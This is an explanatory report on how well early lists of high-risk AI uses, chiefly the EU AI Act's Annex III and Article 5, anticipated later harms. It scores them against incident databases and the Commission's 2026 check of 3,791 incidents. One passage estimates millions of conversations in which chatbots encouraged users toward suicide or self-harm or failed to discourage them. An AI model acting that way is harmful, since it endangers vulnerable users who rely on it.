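# How well early lists of high-risk AI uses anticipated the harms that followed

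## What the early lists were and how they can be scored

Between 2018 and 2021, legislators, ethics panels and groups of researchers listed the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) they thought most dangerous. A *high-risk list* is any such written list of AI uses that its writers considered dangerous enough to need special rules or attention. The best-known example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The EU adopted the act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026.

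All of these lists predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Since then, AI systems have reached billions of people, and journalists, courts and researchers have documented thousands of cases in which they caused harm. We can therefore treat the lists as forecasts and check them against those cases. The result matters for lawmaking, because a law that names dangerous uses in advance protects people only where it names the right ones.

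### Three kinds of list

Laws and bills name uses to attach consequences to them. The AI Act bans some practices outright (Article 5) and puts duties on the makers and users of systems in eight areas, including employment and law enforcement (Annex III). For some other uses, it requires only that people be told they are talking to an AI or looking at artificial content (Article 50, which was Article 52 in the 2021 draft). Ethics guidelines carry no penalties and can name a worry in one sentence without specifying which products it covers, which leaves more room to argue about whether the worry came true. Surveys of experts or the public usually rank their items, so the order can be checked as well as the contents. Reports in which researchers describe the dangers they expected belong with the surveys, though most don't rank them.

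| List | Date | Kind | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on malicious uses of AI | 2018 | Expert report | Attacks that criminals or states might carry out with AI |
| Poll of Americans | 2019 | Public survey | Dangers of AI, rated by members of the public |
| EU ethics guidelines | 2019 | Ethics guidelines | Citizen scoring, hidden AI, autonomous weapons, longer-term fears |
| Warnings about language models | 2019–2021 | Expert papers | Harms that text-generating systems might cause |
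| Workshop on AI and crime | 2020 | Expert survey | Future crimes, ranked by how much they worried the participants |
| Proposal for the AI Act | April 2021 | Law | Banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that need only a notice |

A gap means something different in each kind of list. Legislators may leave a use out of a law because another law already covers it. Fraud, for example, was a crime long before software could clone a voice. In a poll, people can rate only the dangers that the pollsters include. So a missing entry does not always show that a list's writers thought a use harmless, but it does show that the list would not have alerted its readers to that use.

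### The record of harm

Checking the lists against later harms requires a record of those harms, and no public authority publishes a full one. The AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these reports go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to pool or publish them. Researchers rely instead on three main public databases of *incidents*, which are reported events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

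The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by aviation's shared accident records, which helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, through a web form, and editors review it and group all reports of the same event under one number. The editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, drawn from 4,743 reports. The numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of the database's editors. Mengesha and colleagues tallied 5,866 submissions and found that just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them.

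The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with far less human labour. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The category is broad, and one entry for 5 December 2026 records a speech in which the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service warned about AI. On that day AIM listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Only incidents can count as harm in a test of the early lists, and they made up 9,218 of 14,530 entries in an earlier tally by Mengesha and colleagues.

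AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on public submissions and editorial review, much like the AIID, but also includes "issues" wider than a single event. In 2024 it held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, which *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) traced to an estimated 10,000 or more media, research and legal reports.

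All the counts are rising. The AI Index, a yearly Stanford University report that draws on the AIID, recorded 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, increases of 56% and 55% (Williams and Scurrell, *The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026). The figures for past years keep changing because editors go on adding older events (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). Counted by date of entry, the AIID added 466 incident numbers in the twelve months to July 2026, starting from 1153, the first for August 2025 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). AIM grows much faster. It had about 18,100 entries on the OECD's count of early October 2026, so it has since added some 25 a day, or about 9,000 a year.

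Incidents can be added to the AIID years after they happen. In mid-2026, its editors added the June 2021 arrest of a woman in Maryland, allegedly based on a false lead from face recognition software. A use can therefore look harmless for five years because nobody has written up the harm yet.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To see how the scoring works, suppose a panel in 2020 listed ten dangerous uses of AI, including software that marks school exams.

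- If the software later gave pupils wrong marks and somebody documented it, the entry is a *hit*: a listed use that later caused harm of the kind the authors feared.
- If the marking went well but a program for detecting cheats accused innocent pupils, the entry is a *partial hit*. The harm fell in the listed area but outside the specific use. A harm that came about in a different way from the one the panel described also counts as partial.
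- If thieves cloned a parent's voice to extract money and nothing on the list covered this, the theft is a *miss*, a documented harm outside the list.
- If schools used the marking software openly for years and little or no harm came to light, the entry is a *false alarm*. The word "openly" matters here, since a use that nobody adopted, or that happened in secret, has not had a fair test.
- If pupils had already received wrong marks from such software before the panel met, the entry is a *known harm*. The panel may have been right to list it, but it predicted nothing.

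Two ratios summarise the result. *Recall* is the share of documented harm that the list covered, and *precision* is the share of listed uses that went on to cause harm. Recall falls when the authors overlook something, and precision falls when they worry about the wrong things. Say that the panel's ten entries and the 60 incidents that followed break down like this:

| | Listed uses | Later incidents |
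|---|---|---|
| Known harm | 2 | 10 |
| Hit | 3 | 12 |
| Partial hit | 1 | 3 |
| False alarm | 4 | – |
| Miss | – | 35 |

Excluding the harms that were already known leaves eight forecasts and 50 incidents. Recall is then 12 out of 50, or 24%, and precision is 3 out of 8, or 38%. Counting partial hits raises these figures to 30% and 50%. If only full hits count but the known harms are included, recall rises from 24% to 37% (22 out of 60) and precision from 38% to 50% (5 out of 10), because the list gets credit for harms that had already been reported.

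Vague wording also inflates a score. If the panel had written "AI in education" instead of "software that marks exams", the cheating program would have counted as a full hit. A list with the single entry "harmful uses of AI" would score 100% on both measures but be useless. Scores therefore depend on how closely an incident has to match an entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorted 1,901 incidents by whether the companies involved had disclosed the relevant risk in their filings with the US financial regulator, a calculation much like recall. The researchers matched incidents by type of risk, and they concede that matching against the wording of the filings would have found fewer incidents covered.

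A rough recall figure already exists for the AI Act. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to assign each AIID incident to one of the Act's risk classes. An early version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which displays the results, put 35% of incidents in the high-risk class and 3% among the banned practices, so over a third fell under the Act's two strictest headings. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the tool used the Act as adopted, including whatever legislators had added since 2021, and did not account for harms that were already known. The model also makes mistakes. In spot checks of a related task, rating the severity of each harm, Mylius found that about a fifth of the ratings might differ from a human's by a point or two. The European Commission has since run its own check against 3,791 incidents.

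### What distorts a score

Every database described above starts from the news. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to be recorded. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it, and the report has to reach the database and fall within its scope. A chatbot that shocks Americans passes easily. Their example of a harm that does not pass is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. The databases will therefore offer plenty of confirmation for warnings about crashes and fake videos, but make warnings about less visible decisions in banks, personnel departments and welfare offices look like false alarms. Much of Annex III concerns these less visible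 decisions, so incident data probably understate how well its drafters did.

The incidents recorded also depend on what editors choose to look for. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports about its election and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports multiply when AI is in the public eye, and that individual failures may get less coverage once the systems become routine. A use may therefore drop out of the databases because it has become safer or only because its failures get less coverage.

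These biases matter much less for deciding whether a prediction was a hit than for estimating the share of harm a list covered. One well-documented wrongful arrest shows that a feared harm occurred, however many others went unreported, but a claim that a list covered 40% of harm depends on everything the press left out. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which looks back at a threat that did not arrive as expected, likewise uses the AIID to verify particular incidents and draws no conclusions from it about how common each kind was.

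Some harm never reaches a journalist because the victims do not know about it. A rejected job applicant gets the same letter whether a program or a person made the decision. Other harm builds up too slowly to form a distinct event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, names dependency and subtle persuasion as harms that databases are likely to under-count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations with people in the United States about suicide or self-harm ended with a chatbot encouraging the user, or failing to discourage them. From OpenAI's figures and estimates of user numbers, they arrived at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AIID yielded two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, and most of these conversations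 will not have ended in injury. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the database holds almost none of these conversations.

A warning that works can look like a false alarm, because the harm does not happen if a government bans the use or a company drops it. Looking at places and years in which no rule applied partly solves this problem. The AI Act had no legal force before 2024, so until then it could have prevented harm only by making companies cautious, and many of the uses it names remained lawful outside the EU. If such a use was common there and no evidence of harm appeared, prevention is a poor explanation. If hardly anyone adopted the use, it is unclear whether the warning prevented harm or was a false alarm.

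Raw counts of harm reflect how widely a use is deployed as well as how dangerous it is, and deployment varies enormously between uses. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful chatbot conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while all conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, so the systems became safer per conversation but did more harm in total. Scoring a list on total harm therefore rewards guessing which products would become popular, which is a different skill from judging which are dangerous. Raw counts also favor older lists, because harms have had longer to occur. The 2018 report has had eight years for events to prove it right, and the draft AI Act has had five.

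Finally, the databases count incidents inconsistently. In July 2026 the AIID gave one incident number to the moderation software of Discord, a chat platform, which had reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. It gave another to a couple in Florida whom scammers targeted with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. AIM can count one event more than once. Its software tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event, and it can split a story even on the same day, as it did on 4 December 2026 with two entries for one fall in the price of bitcoin. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general commentary.

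In the invented panel, recall can depend heavily on whether it is measured by incidents or by people harmed. Suppose that one of the 12 hits was a scandal with 20,000 victims, and that each of the other 49 incidents hurt one person. Recall would be 24% by incidents and 99.8% by people harmed. If the scandal had instead been one of the 35 misses, recall would still be 24% by incidents but below 0.1% by people harmed.

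## How the European Union drew up its list of high-risk uses

In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, outlined a method for identifying dangerous uses of AI. It published a finished list in April 2021. In between, the European Parliament, which votes on the Commission's drafts but cannot propose laws itself, sent the Commission a rival list. The main record of how the Commission chose its entries is the *Impact Assessment* (2021) that it published with the proposal for the AI Act. The assessment lists the evidence behind each entry, which helps to separate forecasts from harms that had already happened.

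### The White Paper and the Parliament's list

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a policy document that invites comments before any law exists. It suggested that a use of AI should count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and if the use was itself likely to cause significant harm. The Commission gave hospital appointment software as an example of a use that met only the first condition, because a fault in it would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify a law.

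Two groups of uses would count as high-risk in every sector. One was software for hiring and for decisions that affect workers' rights. The other was intrusive surveillance, including remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

The Commission received 1,215 responses by mid-June. Only 449 answered the question about the definition of high risk, and 59% of those supported the definition. Of 408 position papers, 74 called it unclear or in need of improvement, some calling it too broad and others too narrow. Respondents could also name uses they considered high-risk, and most often named autonomous weapons and defence (at least 41 mentions), followed by remote biometric identification (34) and critical infrastructure such as power and water supply (28). AI in political communication and disinformation got 12 mentions. The numbers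 are small and some organisations coordinated their answers, so the ranking is poor evidence of what the public feared. But the Commission had heard about weapons and disinformation before it left both off its list.

The Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). It kept the White Paper's combination of sector and use but filled in both halves. Its risky sectors were employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, the public sector, defence and security, and finance, including banking and insurance. Its risky uses were:

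- recruitment, and the grading and assessment of students
- allocation of public funds, and public decisions with a direct effect on people's rights
- loans, trading, brokering and taxation
- medical treatments and procedures
- electoral processes and political campaigns
- automated driving and traffic management
- autonomous military systems
- energy production and distribution, waste management and emissions control

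Some of these entries are so broad that the Parliament's list will score well on recall partly because of its wording. "Medical treatments and procedures", for example, would match almost any failure of AI in a hospital. The list still has no entry for chatbots, cloned voices or face recognition.

### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, on 21 April 2021. The Commission said that it wanted to intervene only where there was already justified cause for concern or where such concern could reasonably be anticipated in the near future.

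The strictest rules were four bans, in Article 5:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- systems that do the same by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability
- social scoring by public authorities, in which officials rate people's trustworthiness and then treat them badly in matters unrelated to the conduct they were rated on
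- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, except in cases such as a search for a missing child, an imminent terrorist attack or a suspect in a serious crime

The first two bans did not cover manipulation that cost people only money.

High-risk uses ranked below the banned ones, and their providers would have to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applied to products that EU safety law already covered and that needed an outside inspection before sale, such as medical devices, lifts and some machinery and toys. AI counted as high-risk if it was such a product or a safety component of one. Cars and aircraft counted as such products too, but the proposal would not apply to them directly, and lawmakers would only have to take its requirements into account when they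 next wrote rules for those vehicles. The Parliament's entries on medicine and automated driving largely fell into this first category.

The other route was Annex III, which listed uses in eight areas. The right-hand column of the table shows the main uses that the Parliament and the national governments had added by the time the Act passed in 2024.

| Area | Main uses in the 2021 proposal | Main additions by 2024 |
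|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification of people, live or from recordings | Sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity | Critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | Admission to schools and courses, marking, entrance tests | Deciding what level of education a person can get, detecting cheating in tests |
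| Employment | Job advertising, screening applicants, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks, monitoring staff | No new type of use |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, dispatch of emergency services | Life and health insurance, triage of emergency patients |
| Law enforcement | Predicting offences, lie detectors, weighing evidence, profiling, detecting deepfakes | No new type of use |
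| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessment of travellers, document checks, asylum and visa applications | Identifying people at borders |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law | Influencing elections, referendums or voters |

In the original version, the title of the last area mentioned democratic processes, but the only use listed under it concerned courts. That version also classed police software for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) as high-risk, but not software for making them.

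The Commission proposed only a notice for chatbots and deepfakes, in Article 52. A company offering a chatbot had to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake had to disclose that it was artificial, with exceptions for police work, free expression and the arts. The deepfake rule covered images, sound and video but not text. A similar notice applied to emotion recognition and to software that sorts people by their bodily features. In the impact assessment, the Commission described these notices as minimal requirements for "certain low-risk AI systems", although it cited a 2020 report, partly by the EU's police agency Europol, that called deepfakes an emerging threat to public security. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose AI only later, and a ban on sexual deepfakes followed in 2026.

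### How the Commission chose

The Commission took its first possible uses for the list from a draft report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which described 132 uses of AI, including systems for marking school work, matching children to daycare centres and granting loans in seven minutes. It added the uses named by the Parliament and in the consultation, and drew on court cases, academic studies and a trial of the EU's ethics guidelines with more than 350 participants.

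It then assessed each use against ten criteria:

1. how widely people already use the system, or are about to
2. whether it has already caused harm or given rise to serious concern
3. how severe the harm could be
4. how many people, or entire groups, it could affect
5. whether it could cause more than one kind of harm
6. how far people depend on the outcome and whether they can opt out
7. how vulnerable they are in relation to whoever uses the system
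8. whether the outcome can be reversed
9. whether victims have effective legal remedies
10. whether existing EU law already prevents or greatly reduces the risk

The Commission kept a use only if it found harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and rated the likelihood and severity of that harm as high. An annex to the assessment lists the results in a table of nine entries, which became the eight areas of Annex III. The judgements are in words, without scores. The entry on public benefits, for example, is based on growing use in the EU, the importance of benefits to recipients, the large numbers affected, the lack of any alternative and signs of existing harm.

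This method favored uses that were already known. An ISO catalogue of applications lists what developers had built or planned by 2020, and the first two criteria gave weight to wide use and past problems. A product that few people used yet could still qualify under the other eight criteria, but only if someone had thought to assess it.

The European Commission wrote that legal challenges were multiplying but that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, because nobody had the data or the means to monitor it. The Commission therefore relied on its criteria, expert reports and individual cases.

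The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead, considered an early draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020 and gave a negative opinion (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021). Among other things, the board wanted a clear "substantiation" of the high-risk list and a firm justification for the four bans. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, unpredictable and keep changing. The Commission resubmitted the assessment in February 2021 and got a positive opinion, whose one remaining criticism concerned the cost estimates.

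Some of the harms addressed by Annex III were already known when the Commission drew it up. The Commission's table mentions an "indication of harm" for seven of the nine entries. Under public benefits, it cites a Dutch court ruling of February 2020 on SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and a report that a Swedish program had stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people. The education entry cites errors in the calculation of Ireland's school-leaving grades in 2020, and the employment entry cites an Italian ruling that the delivery company Deliveroo had used a discriminatory algorithm. The entry on policing and migration cites visa software that the British government had dropped after complaints of bias.

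For police and courts, the "indication of harm" consists of opaque software and a high probability of biased training data. This is closer to an expectation of harm than a record of it, although the sources for the courts include a well-known 2016 investigation of bias in American software for predicting crime. The entries also cover more than the cases behind them. Most of the evidence on employment concerns recruitment, but the entry also covers promotion and dismissal, so harm from automated dismissals could still count as a correct prediction.

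The two entries in Annex III without any indication of harm, critical infrastructure and the dispatch of emergency services, are the most purely predictive. The Commission based them on the severity of the possible harm, since a wrong decision could kill people and could not be undone. The sources for the emergency entry include an ISO description of a system for simulating earthquakes, which has little to do with how ambulances might be misdirected.

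### What the Commission left out

The tenth criterion, protection by existing law, explains most of the differences from the Parliament's list. The European Commission gave these reasons for leaving out uses that the Parliament had named:

| Use | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Elections and political campaigns | Two other proposals, the Digital Services Act and the e-Privacy Regulation, would cover them |
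| Military systems | Defence falls under the EU's common foreign and security policy, outside the scope of the law |
| Algorithmic trading | A 2017 regulation already governed it extensively |
| Brokering, taxation and emissions control | Existing law was sufficient and there was too little evidence of harm from AI |

The Commission said it might add the last group of uses later. The military exclusion was a question of legal powers, and it left out the danger that respondents to the consultation had mentioned most often.

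The reason given for elections is the weakest. Neither of the two laws existed yet. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, but it regulates online platforms, so it covers the sites that spread a fake video and not the person who makes it. The e-Privacy Regulation never passed, and in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The Commission had also been warned about elections. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered, listed damage to free elections among the recurring effects of AI that were already visible. Its examples were the false news stories around the 2016 US presidential election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data.

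The Commission rejected several other bans. It considered prohibiting the profiling and "micro-targeting" of voters and consumers, meaning messages tailored to exploit what a company knows about each person, but again pointed to the Digital Services Act and to data protection and consumer law. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked for bans on predictive policing, on AI in the allocation of benefits and in border control, and on software that rates individuals' risk of offending. The Commission put these uses in Annex III instead, arguing that they could do good under proper safeguards. It noted that human officials are biased too and that well-designed software might reduce discrimination.

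Critics soon named other gaps. In *AIA in-depth #3a*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked for telecommunications, the internet and financial infrastructure to be added to the list, along with personalised teaching software and systems that predict fraud in public services. It wanted a ban on AI that counts votes. It also argued that the law should consider a system's foreseeable uses as well as its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states. This last objection concerns more than missing entries, because a provider can keep a product out of Annex III by describing its purpose differently, and a chatbot that does many things may have no listed purpose at all.

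### The alternative that might have caught more

The Commission considered an alternative to a fixed list, in which the law would set general criteria and each provider would have to use them to judge the risk of its own system. EU data protection law already takes a similar approach by requiring organisations to decide for themselves whether their handling of personal data is likely to create a high risk.

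The European Commission conceded that using general criteria would be more dynamic and could catch high-risk uses that its own assessment had missed. It rejected the idea because companies would face "significant legal uncertainty" and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them. A provider of recruitment software can find recruitment listed in Annex III, but under general criteria it would have to weigh severity, dependence and reversibility, and a regulator might later disagree with the result.

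The Commission could also have defended the list by pointing to companies' incentives, though it did not do so at this point. Its scrutiny papers put the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A company judging its own product against general criteria would therefore have had a reason to find it harmless, and the criteria might have caught fewer uses in practice than they were written to cover. But a regulator or court could at least have applied general criteria to a new product after something went wrong. Under a closed list, a use that nobody had thought of stays outside the high-risk rules until somebody changes the list.

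The Commission reserved a power to amend the list, but only by adding uses within the eight areas. It kept this limit even though it had rejected the White Paper's broad sectors because they did not help identify particular uses. A document system in a court may be harmless, for example, and a dangerous application may appear in a sector that looks safe. ALLAI objected that the limit made the law less future-proof, and the objection is sound if new harms tend to appear in areas the drafters had not considered.

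### What the Act of 2024 added

National governments began to widen the list within months. By the end of 2021 the Council of the EU (2021), where they negotiate, had added digital infrastructure to Annex III. It had also extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those made vulnerable by their social or economic situation.

Legislators expanded the list further before the Act passed. The final Annex III, reprinted by the civil liberties group Statewatch as *Annex I*, opens with a longer entry on biometrics that includes emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive traits. Under essential services, legislators added risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The Parliament had named insurance as a risky sector in 2020, but neither its list of uses nor the Commission's had included it.

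The Commission had left elections to other laws, but the list later gained an entry for systems meant to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. The entry excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign. Because it depends on intended purpose, it fits software sold for persuading voters much better than a general image generator that somebody uses to fake a video of a candidate.

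Legislators removed some entries, including police software for detecting deepfakes. They expanded Article 5 to prohibit predicting, from profiling alone, that a person will commit a crime, a narrower version of a ban that the Commission had refused in 2021. They also brought back self-assessment, but only as a way for providers to exempt systems that fall under Annex III. A provider may conclude that such a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, as long as the provider records its reasons and the system does not profile people.

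Legislators had the benefit of hindsight for any of these additions that they agreed after the release of ChatGPT. The scope of the entries was still unsettled in 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include sections on whether a human's part in a decision affects a system's classification and on uses that count as high-risk only when they concern individual people.

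## The European Commission's check of its list against 3,791 incidents

The AI Act requires the Commission to check once a year whether the high-risk uses in Annex III and the bans in Article 5 need changing. The first check was due in August 2025. According to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (2025), the Commission postponed it because rules on general-purpose AI were about to take effect and seemed more urgent. The results appeared on 20 May 2026 in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. This was the first time the Commission, which had drafted the list, compared it with a large body of recorded harm. The report did not review the eight areas of Annex III, because the Commission does not have to review those until August 2028.

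### How the Commission sorted the incidents

The Commission examined all 3,791 incidents that AIM, the OECD's automated news monitor, listed from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. Negotiators had finished the text of the Act just before this period, so legislators could not have seen these reports when they settled the list, although they already knew about many of the types of harm. The timing also means that the Commission tested the 2024 list, including the later additions on emotion recognition, insurance and elections, rather than its own 2021 draft.

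The Commission sorted the incidents into six categories and gave rough shares for most of them. The numbers in the last column are calculated from those shares.

| Category | Typical incidents | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Copyright disputes, privacy violations, military uses | Almost half | Up to 1,900 |
| Annex I products | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles | About 10% | 380 |
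| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Deepfakes without a label | Not given | About 400, together with the next row |
| Hypothetical risks | Events that had not yet caused harm | Not given | See above |
| Possibly prohibited practices (Article 5) | Live face recognition, emotion recognition at work, sexual deepfakes, scams | About 20% | 760 |
| Possibly Annex III | Face recognition by police, border control, benefits, education, courts and elections | About 10% | 380 |

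The Commission selected around 30% of the incidents, or about 1,140, for closer study. It compared two thirds of these with the bans and one third, about 380, with Annex III, the high-risk list. So only about one in ten of the reported incidents fell in any of the list's eight areas.

Even that figure overstates what the list covers, because each area is wider than the uses named in it. The Commission judged that a "substantial portion" of the 380 matched a listed use. Its examples include software that scans CVs, an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefits as possible fraudsters, and police tools that assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. It considered other incidents too minor to count as high-risk, such as those involving cameras that catch traffic offences or measure crowd density. Some press summaries contained too little information for a decision. A "considerable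 number" of incidents therefore fell in a listed area but not clearly under any listed use, and are partial hits at best. The share of incidents that Annex III names outright must be below 10%, but the Commission's wording does not show how far below.

The 20% figure from the comparison with the bans is an even weaker measure of coverage, because it includes practices that the Commission merely thought harmful enough to consider banning. The Commission found that Article 5 clearly covered only some of them.

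The European Commission explained that it used phrases such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions because it could not classify the incidents with certainty. AIM publishes only short summaries of news reports, and these often lack the details needed to place an incident in a legal category. For instance, whether a system falls under Annex III can depend on its intended purpose, which a news report may not mention. The Commission had also not yet finished its guidelines on how to interpret the high-risk entries, so their meaning was still partly open.

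The total of 3,791 is also uncertain. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning method with language models in November 2024, in the middle of the period, and has been reclassifying earlier entries since, so a search for the same dates today could give a different number.

### What the Act did not clearly cover

The Commission combined the incidents with comments from national governments and a public consultation. It flagged these uses as uncovered or in need of monitoring:

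| Use | Position under the Act | Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, including of children | Not covered by the bans on manipulating people, since nobody manipulates the victims into doing anything | Called it a potential gap in the bans |
| Scams | Banned only if the AI plausibly caused significant financial harm and the other conditions for a ban apply | Will watch how national authorities interpret "significant" |
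| Political disinformation | Within an Annex III area, but not clearly a listed use | Left the question to its guidelines |
| Companion and therapy chatbots | Mostly outside Annex III, unless they recognise emotions | Will collect evidence |
| Screening of tenants and of customers for telecoms and utilities | Not clearly covered by the entries on essential services | Will monitor the whole area |
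| Car, home, disability and professional liability insurance | Not mentioned, as the list names only life and health insurance | Will monitor the whole area |
| Debt collection | No listed use | Will monitor how widely companies use it and what harm it does |

Only sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation emerged from the incident data. Governments or respondents to the consultation raised the other uses. This is unsurprising for a database built on news, which rarely covers a landlord's software turning down a tenant. The absence of chatbots is more surprising, since their failures attract reporters, but few cases had reached the databases by then.

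The Commission's reasoning on chatbots shows how a product can fall outside several rules. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for a mental illness is probably a medical device, which must meet separate, stricter requirements. One that manipulates its users into harming themselves might violate Article 5 of the AI Act. If the maker instead calls its chatbot a wellbeing tool and it does not manipulate users in this way, the main duty left under the Act is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Commission thought this notice might reduce some of the risk, but it is hard to see how it would help people who knowingly choose an AI companion. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objected that the Commission had merely decided to keep monitoring a type of product already linked to deaths in Europe.

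Unlike the 2021 draft, the final Act can cover financial harm from scams if the harm is significant. But it is not yet clear how much money has to be lost, or whether many small thefts would together count as significant.

Sexual deepfakes are the only flagged use that led to a change in the law, but the Commission's check did not prompt it. In March 2026, the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover them (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). Lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, according to a Portuguese government summary (digitalGOV, 2026, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*). The Commission published its findings thirteen days later. The new ban, part of the European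 Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), takes effect in December 2026.

The Commission put several other suggestions on its list for monitoring: malware, emotion recognition in migration, addictive product design, decisions to order evacuations or lockdowns, and software that helps officials grant gun or driving licences. It was less worried about personalised teaching software for self-study. ALLAI had wanted teaching software of this general kind on the high-risk list in 2021, but the Commission found no incidents involving self-study systems and little evidence of high risk. This only weakly supports leaving them out, because the news is unlikely to cover a pupil who was taught badly by a program.

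### What governments and the consultation wanted

When the Commission consulted national governments in May and June 2025, most of those present saw no need for more bans, and many saw no need to change Annex III. Nine governments confirmed their view on the bans in writing, and seven did so on Annex III. They considered changes premature because the bans had applied only since February 2025, enforcement had not begun, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

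This is a good reason to wait before judging whether the rules work, but a much weaker reason to wait before judging whether the list names the right uses, because harm from unlisted uses happens whether or not the authorities enforce the rules on listed ones. The wait could also be long. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The Commission has to carry out its next annual check in 2026, before either date.

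The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Organisations sent 409 of them, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society groups. About 20% of all respondents proposed new or wider entries in Annex III, and slightly more than 10% proposed further bans. Most did not support removing any entry.

The 20% includes only people who had a complaint about Annex III and wrote it down. The other 80% did not necessarily approve of the list, because the European Commission counted everyone who had not answered the question as satisfied. The consultation also covered many other subjects, so a software company that responded about the definition of a safety component may have had no opinion on tenant screening.

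### The MIT tracker's different answer

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives a second estimate, using a language model to sort cases in the AI Incident Database by risk level. The current version, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, classes 26% of incidents as high-risk and 5% as prohibited. The early version, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, classed 35% as high-risk and 3% as prohibited.

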